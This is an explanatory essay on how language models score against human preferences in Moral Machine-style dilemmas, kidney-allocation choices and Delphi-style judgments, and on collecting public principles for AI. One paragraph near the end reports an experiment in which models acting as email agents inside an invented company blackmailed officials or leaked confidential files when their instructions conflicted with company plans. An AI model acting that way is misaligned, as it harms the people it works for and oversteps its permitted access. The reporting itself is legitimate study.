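bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. The table uses their rounded figures for GPT-4 on the six factors where they describe a clear gap.

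| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

The squares add up to 0.61, so the distance is the square root of that, 0.78. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto report distances from 0.6 to 0.8 for the GPT-4 family, which came closer to people than any other family they tested.

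The test does not count declining to choose as an answer. Takemoto discarded every response that did not clearly pick a case, which was about 5% of the responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 20% from the smaller Llama 2 model. He left out a larger Llama 2 model because it almost never picked a case. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) supplied the beginning of the answer ("it should save..."), so that in most cases the model could only complete it with one group or the other. Most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys declined to choose by gender, fitness or status, so a model that declines such a question may be closer to them than one that answers it.

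The test also doesn't measure whether a model's reasons are sound. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had saved the smaller of two groups, it repeatedly answered that this would result in fewer deaths. It gave the same explanation when the groups were equal in size. If its choices had matched the human averages, the distance would have been short even though the explanation was still wrong.

### Do larger models come closer to people?

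In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 language model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Some were the same model with extended reasoning switched on or off. Standard models answered 10,000 dilemmas, and models that reason at length before answering answered 5,000.

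Distance fell as models grew larger, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters to the power of −0.10. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters has a distance about 21% smaller, and halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many. Size explained about half of the variation between models, though the sizes of the proprietary models are outside estimates. Release date made no measurable difference after accounting for size, but nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

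Extended reasoning was also associated with shorter distances, mostly in small models. Based on the paper's fitted coefficients, the reduction is about 30% for models with one billion parameters, 20% for ten billion and 9% for 100 billion.

The earlier study of 52 models found a similar link with size among open models, but updates changed a model's distance from human preferences unpredictably. The distance was 0.8 for Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and 1.6 for Llama 3.1 at the same size. It rose from 1.1 to 1.2 to 2.0 over three successive versions of Google's small Gemma model. Developers were presumably not trying to match the Moral Machine results, so there is no reason to expect steady progress towards them.

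These figures need a baseline, such as a model that tosses a coin in every dilemma. All nine of its effects would be zero, so its distance from human preferences would be the square root of the sum of the squared human effects, which is about 1.1. The median distance among all the open models in the 2025 study was 1.2, so half of them were no closer to human preferences than the coin-tossing model. The proprietary models had a median of 0.9, which is better than coin tossing, but not by much. On one of Takemoto's fitted lines, a model needs roughly ten billion parameters to match coin tossing, and one with 1,000 billion reaches a distance of about 0.7.

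Jin and colleagues used a different scale, from 0 for a perfect match to 2.45 for the largest possible mismatch. They considered only the six factors that concern who the victims are and how many there are, and compared the shares of dilemmas in which people and models spared each side. Only three of their 19 models scored below 0.6. If the human shares lie near the middle of the ranges across countries, flipping a coin to decide each dilemma would score about 0.5, which is among the best scores in the study.

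A coin does well because most of the human preferences are mild, and both measures punish a model heavily for being too sure.

### From a 60–40 split to near-certainty

Language models showed strong preferences in nearly every study. GPT-4's effects for species and number were above 0.9, meaning that it spared humans, and larger groups, in more than 95% of the dilemmas designed to test those factors. People's effects were about 0.6, meaning that they made the same choices about 80% of the time. Of the models Jin and colleagues tested, GPT-4o Mini differed most from people, mainly because it gave all-or-nothing answers, such as saving humans over animals every time. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the models' preferences in such tests as exaggerated and almost deterministic.

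Jin and colleagues had set their models to give the most probable answer each time, which may account for some of this. But Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, kept random sampling on and found the same thing. They took 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of human participants and asked each model 60 times which patient in each pair should get the one available kidney. People went against the majority's choice in 17.3% of their answers. For the models, the figure was between 0.2% and 6.2%.

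Suppose 60% of people would spare group A in a dilemma and 40% would spare group B. The human effect is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The table compares three ways a model could answer.

| The model's answers | Model's effect | Gap from people | Agrees with a randomly chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 60% |
| A in 60% of cases, at random | 0.2 | 0 | 52% |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.2 | 50% |

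Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that gives each answer as often as people do will agree with a random person 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always says A will agree 60% of the time, even though it matches the distribution of opinion less closely. Training a model to predict individual verdicts, and scoring it by how many it gets right, therefore rewards it for always giving the majority answer, even when 40% of people disagree.

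If such a model made 1,000 decisions, it would decide against group B every time, even though 400 in every 1,000 people would have sided with that group. Averaging preferences, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, has a similar effect when the car always chooses the highest-scoring option. Chatbots add a further problem because each user sees only one answer and can't tell from it that four in ten people would disagree.

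But if a model copied the split at random, two people who asked for advice about the same dilemma could get opposite answers for no reason. It would be more useful for the model to tell both of them that people are divided, and why.

#### Why tuning may cause it

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the way a population would divide on a question, rather than asking the models what the car should do. It used 20 sets of human data, including the Moral Machine's. A score of 100 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than assuming that all answers were equally popular. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Moral dilemmas and gambles were among the harder tasks, and models did better at predicting the opinions people report in ordinary surveys.

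A language model first learns to continue text from many different writers, which encourages it to give some probability to every answer that people commonly give. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and produce responses that raters like, which pushes it toward a single good answer. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after tuning and found that tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions tuning made the predictions worse.

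They measured disagreement by entropy, which for two answers is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when people divide evenly. The benefit of tuning disappeared at around 0.8. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97, well into the range where tuning did harm. The Moral Machine's result for age, 74.5% to 25.5%, has an entropy of 0.82, about where tuning stopped helping.

Extended reasoning did not meaningfully improve predictions of other people's verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly when it reasoned first, from 40.8 to 39.5. This does not contradict Takemoto's result, because his models gave their own verdicts. But it is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning necessarily gives a model a better picture of what people think. Hu and colleagues suspect that people often answer by rules of thumb, and that step-by-step reasoning is too orderly to imitate them.

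#### Where people disagree

Models' exaggeration is more worrying because, on divisive questions, the view they exaggerate is often not the majority's. Dickerson and colleagues tested models on pairs of patients awaiting a transplant, which Boerstler and colleagues had used to test whether people's answers were stable. The models agreed with nearly everyone when one patient was better on every count, but on several of the controversial pairs, most models chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had been waiting.

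Some models based their choices on a single feature. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of how much that patient drank or how ill they were. People also put age first, but some chose the older patient when the younger one was both a heavy drinker and a cancer survivor.

The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across nearly all the pairs, but most models hardly ever did, and rewording the option, for instance as "I need more information", made little difference. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports a related pattern in advice about real-life dilemmas. Models agreed with people when there was a consensus, but didn't reflect the range of opinion when people disagreed. They also justified their judgments with a narrower range of values than people did. Prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the gap, so models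 may be able to produce some of the missing variety when asked.

### What does a short distance prove?

The target includes the preferences for higher-status people, fitter people and women, which large majorities disown when a survey lets them. Imagine a model that gives no weight at all to age, gender, fitness or status, as German law requires of a driverless car, and copies the human averages exactly on the other five factors. Its distance comes entirely from the four effects it leaves out:

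√(0.49² + 0.35² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.64

The best model in the 2025 study, a version of GPT-4, had a distance of 0.6. A fully impartial model therefore couldn't do noticeably better, even if it agreed with people about everything else. Any model with a distance much below 0.64 must be using at least one of the four features to decide who lives, so closer alignment beyond that point means more discrimination.

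A model's distance from human choices doesn't show whether the model corrects a human prejudice or has the opposite one. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus were far from people largely because they tended to spare lower-status people (an effect of −0.3, against 0.3 for humans) and less fit people (about −0.5, against 0.2). Those two factors give a distance of about 0.9, out of a total of 1.2. The developers may have trained the models to protect disadvantaged people, and the Moral Machine's visitors also asked for equal treatment by status when they set the sliders. But an effect of −0.5 means choosing the less fit group in three dilemmas out of four, which is not equal treatment.

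Jin and colleagues call the human data the "ground truth for alignment", but warn a few lines later that it describes what people chose, not what a system should do. Takemoto likewise writes that his measure refers to the aggregate preferences of mostly Western participants, not to any universal moral standard. Yet he also concludes that larger models offer "improved reliability" for applications where ethical failures would be serious. His data support only the narrower claim that larger models resemble the averages more closely and vary less from one another.

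#### Other languages, other wording

The averages also obscure differences between languages. Jin and colleagues translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages and presented each in both orders, for a total of 98,440. Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to people overall, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. It gave animals more weight in one group of languages, which included Georgian and Filipino, than in others. Most models were no further from people in languages with few speakers than in widely spoken ones, which is encouraging. But a model's advice about who should live would still depend on the language of the question. The comparison with people is also imprecise, because the human data are grouped by country and a language like Spanish is spoken in many countries.

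Rewording a dilemma usually had little effect on the answers in a test that covered only two models and 14 languages. Each dilemma was paraphrased five ways, and at least four of the five answers agreed 76% of the time. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reuses Takemoto's dilemmas to study the same problem, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) cites it as evidence that changing the prompt template can alter a model's moral judgments.

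Sauter and Schirmer studied changes to a dilemma that people do consider relevant. They took dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to free hostages, and wrote up to three variations of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and the third turned a stranger into a relative. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to favor breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

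People's verdicts shifted in the same direction as the models', but different details had the largest effect. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the relative made the largest difference (12 points) and the stated benefits the smallest (8 points), while most models responded most to the stated benefits. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor predictor of whether it would shift when they did. One small model matched the human majority on only 35% of the originals and GPT-4o Mini matched 65%, yet the small model's shifts were closer to the human ones in two of the three variations. The survey was small, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain. Still, a regulator who had checked a model against average verdicts would know little about how it would treat a case with an unfamiliar detail.

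A model's verdicts can also differ from its behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers' models could send email and read confidential files inside an invented company. When their instructions conflicted with the company's new plans, some blackmailed officials or leaked secrets, although they did well on ordinary tests of safety and judgment.

### Training on the verdicts

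Training a language model on crowd verdicts builds them into the system, whereas the results of a test can be ignored. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a very small model, with about 104,000 parameters, on Moral Machine data. They used only the 5.4 million verdicts from visitors who had completed the demographic survey, and held out 1.7 million of them for testing. The model predicted 77% of those correctly. No model could reach 100%, because visitors gave conflicting answers to similar dilemmas.

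The training worked as intended, and the resulting model ranked human lives, with homeless people near the bottom. When the researchers changed who was in each group, a group's predicted chance of being preferred rose by 12 percentage points if it included a pregnant woman and by nine if it included a girl. The chance fell by ten points if the group included a criminal, six for an elderly woman and four for a homeless person.

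The model is small enough that Goel and colleagues could look for where such biases arise inside it. The bias against criminals appeared mainly in the first of its two layers, and they suggest suppressing it there. That may be difficult, because when they disabled 45 neurons that seemed to carry the model's moral scores, its agreement with those scores dropped only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Even with a perfect tool for removing biases, someone would have to decide which ones to remove, since the penalty for being homeless and the bonus for being a child are both just patterns in the data.

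Larger models also learn from human verdicts, to a limited extent. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 kidney decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more decisions from each person. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% correct to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same answers. When the data included coin flips, the models learned how often people flip but not in which cases. More than 60% of the models' flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

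#### Delphi

The best-known attempt to train a model to make general moral judgments was Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in October 2021. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. The judgments came from crowd workers, mostly American, and many of the situations came from Reddit and advice columns. Users typed in an action and got a short verdict. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong. In the team's own tests, human raters accepted about 92% of its answers.

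Users of Delphi's public demonstration soon found worse mistakes. They could get it to approve of genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy. It also rated being straight as more acceptable than being gay. The first mistake suggests that the system relied on the tone of a phrase, since "makes everybody happy" usually accompanies harmless actions. The second looks more like a prejudice in the text or judgments it was trained on.

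Zeerak Talat and colleagues replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that better data would not solve the underlying problem. Delphi predicted what a crowd worker would say but phrased the prediction as a ruling, such as "It's wrong". It could not give reasons or take part in an argument, which Talat and colleagues regard as essential to ethics. It also combined many people's judgments and presented the average of a particular group as if it were morality in general. The first two points also apply to a car that follows Moral Machine verdicts.

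In a 2025 journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Delphi's developers described it more cautiously, as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. They acknowledged its limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They also grounded the project in Rawls's early work, but a crowd worker who labels a one-line situation falls well short of Rawls's competent judge. Their more promising suggestion, also Rawlsian, is to combine the learned judgments with explicit moral rules, so that a rule against killing could overrule a verdict produced by a cheerful phrase.

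### Asking for principles instead

Two AI companies have asked the public about rules or responses rather than about whom to save. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. About 1,000 Americans helped write a different list using Polis, a website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

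The organisers kept statements with broad support across the opinion groups identified from the votes, merged similar ones and reworded them for training. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's list placed more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on it was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's list and showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories.

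OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, compared people's judgments with the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible responses to questions on which values differ, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and turned disagreements between the two sets of rankings into proposed amendments. It adopted some, postponed others and declined the rest, so the project's direct effect was on the written rules.

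The table applies three questions to each source of judgments.

| Source | Did people see others' reasons? | Did they have a chance to revise? | Could they reject the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | No | No | No |
| Kidney decisions | No | No | In one version, by flipping a coin |
| Delphi's crowd workers | No | No | Partly, by calling an action neutral |
| Collective Constitutional AI | They saw others' statements, but no debate | No organised second round | Yes, by passing or writing another statement |
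| OpenAI's project | No, but they gave their own | No organised second round | Partly, by marking responses unacceptable |

Collective Constitutional AI does best on the last question. If the Moral Machine had worked this way, a visitor could have written "A car should ignore people's social status", and others could have voted for it. That statement would have been more useful to a lawmaker than many thousands of forced choices between executives and homeless people. OpenAI's project does best on reasons, because an explanation helps the company tell whether a participant objected to a rule or misread the response. But the explanations went to the company and not to the other participants, so nobody had to answer an objection.

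Neither project would count as a full version of CREP, which also tests judgments against ethical theories. A principle can be as prejudiced as a verdict, and people can vote for one just as quickly. But a principle is at least easier to challenge, because it is written out in words, whereas it would be hidden in a list of weights or a trained model.

The public constitution included only statements with broad support, so it left out those that divided participants. This avoids turning a 60–40 split into a rule for everyone, but it leaves the model without public guidance on those questions. The model will still answer when a user asks about them, and its answer will depend on its other training and its developers' choices.
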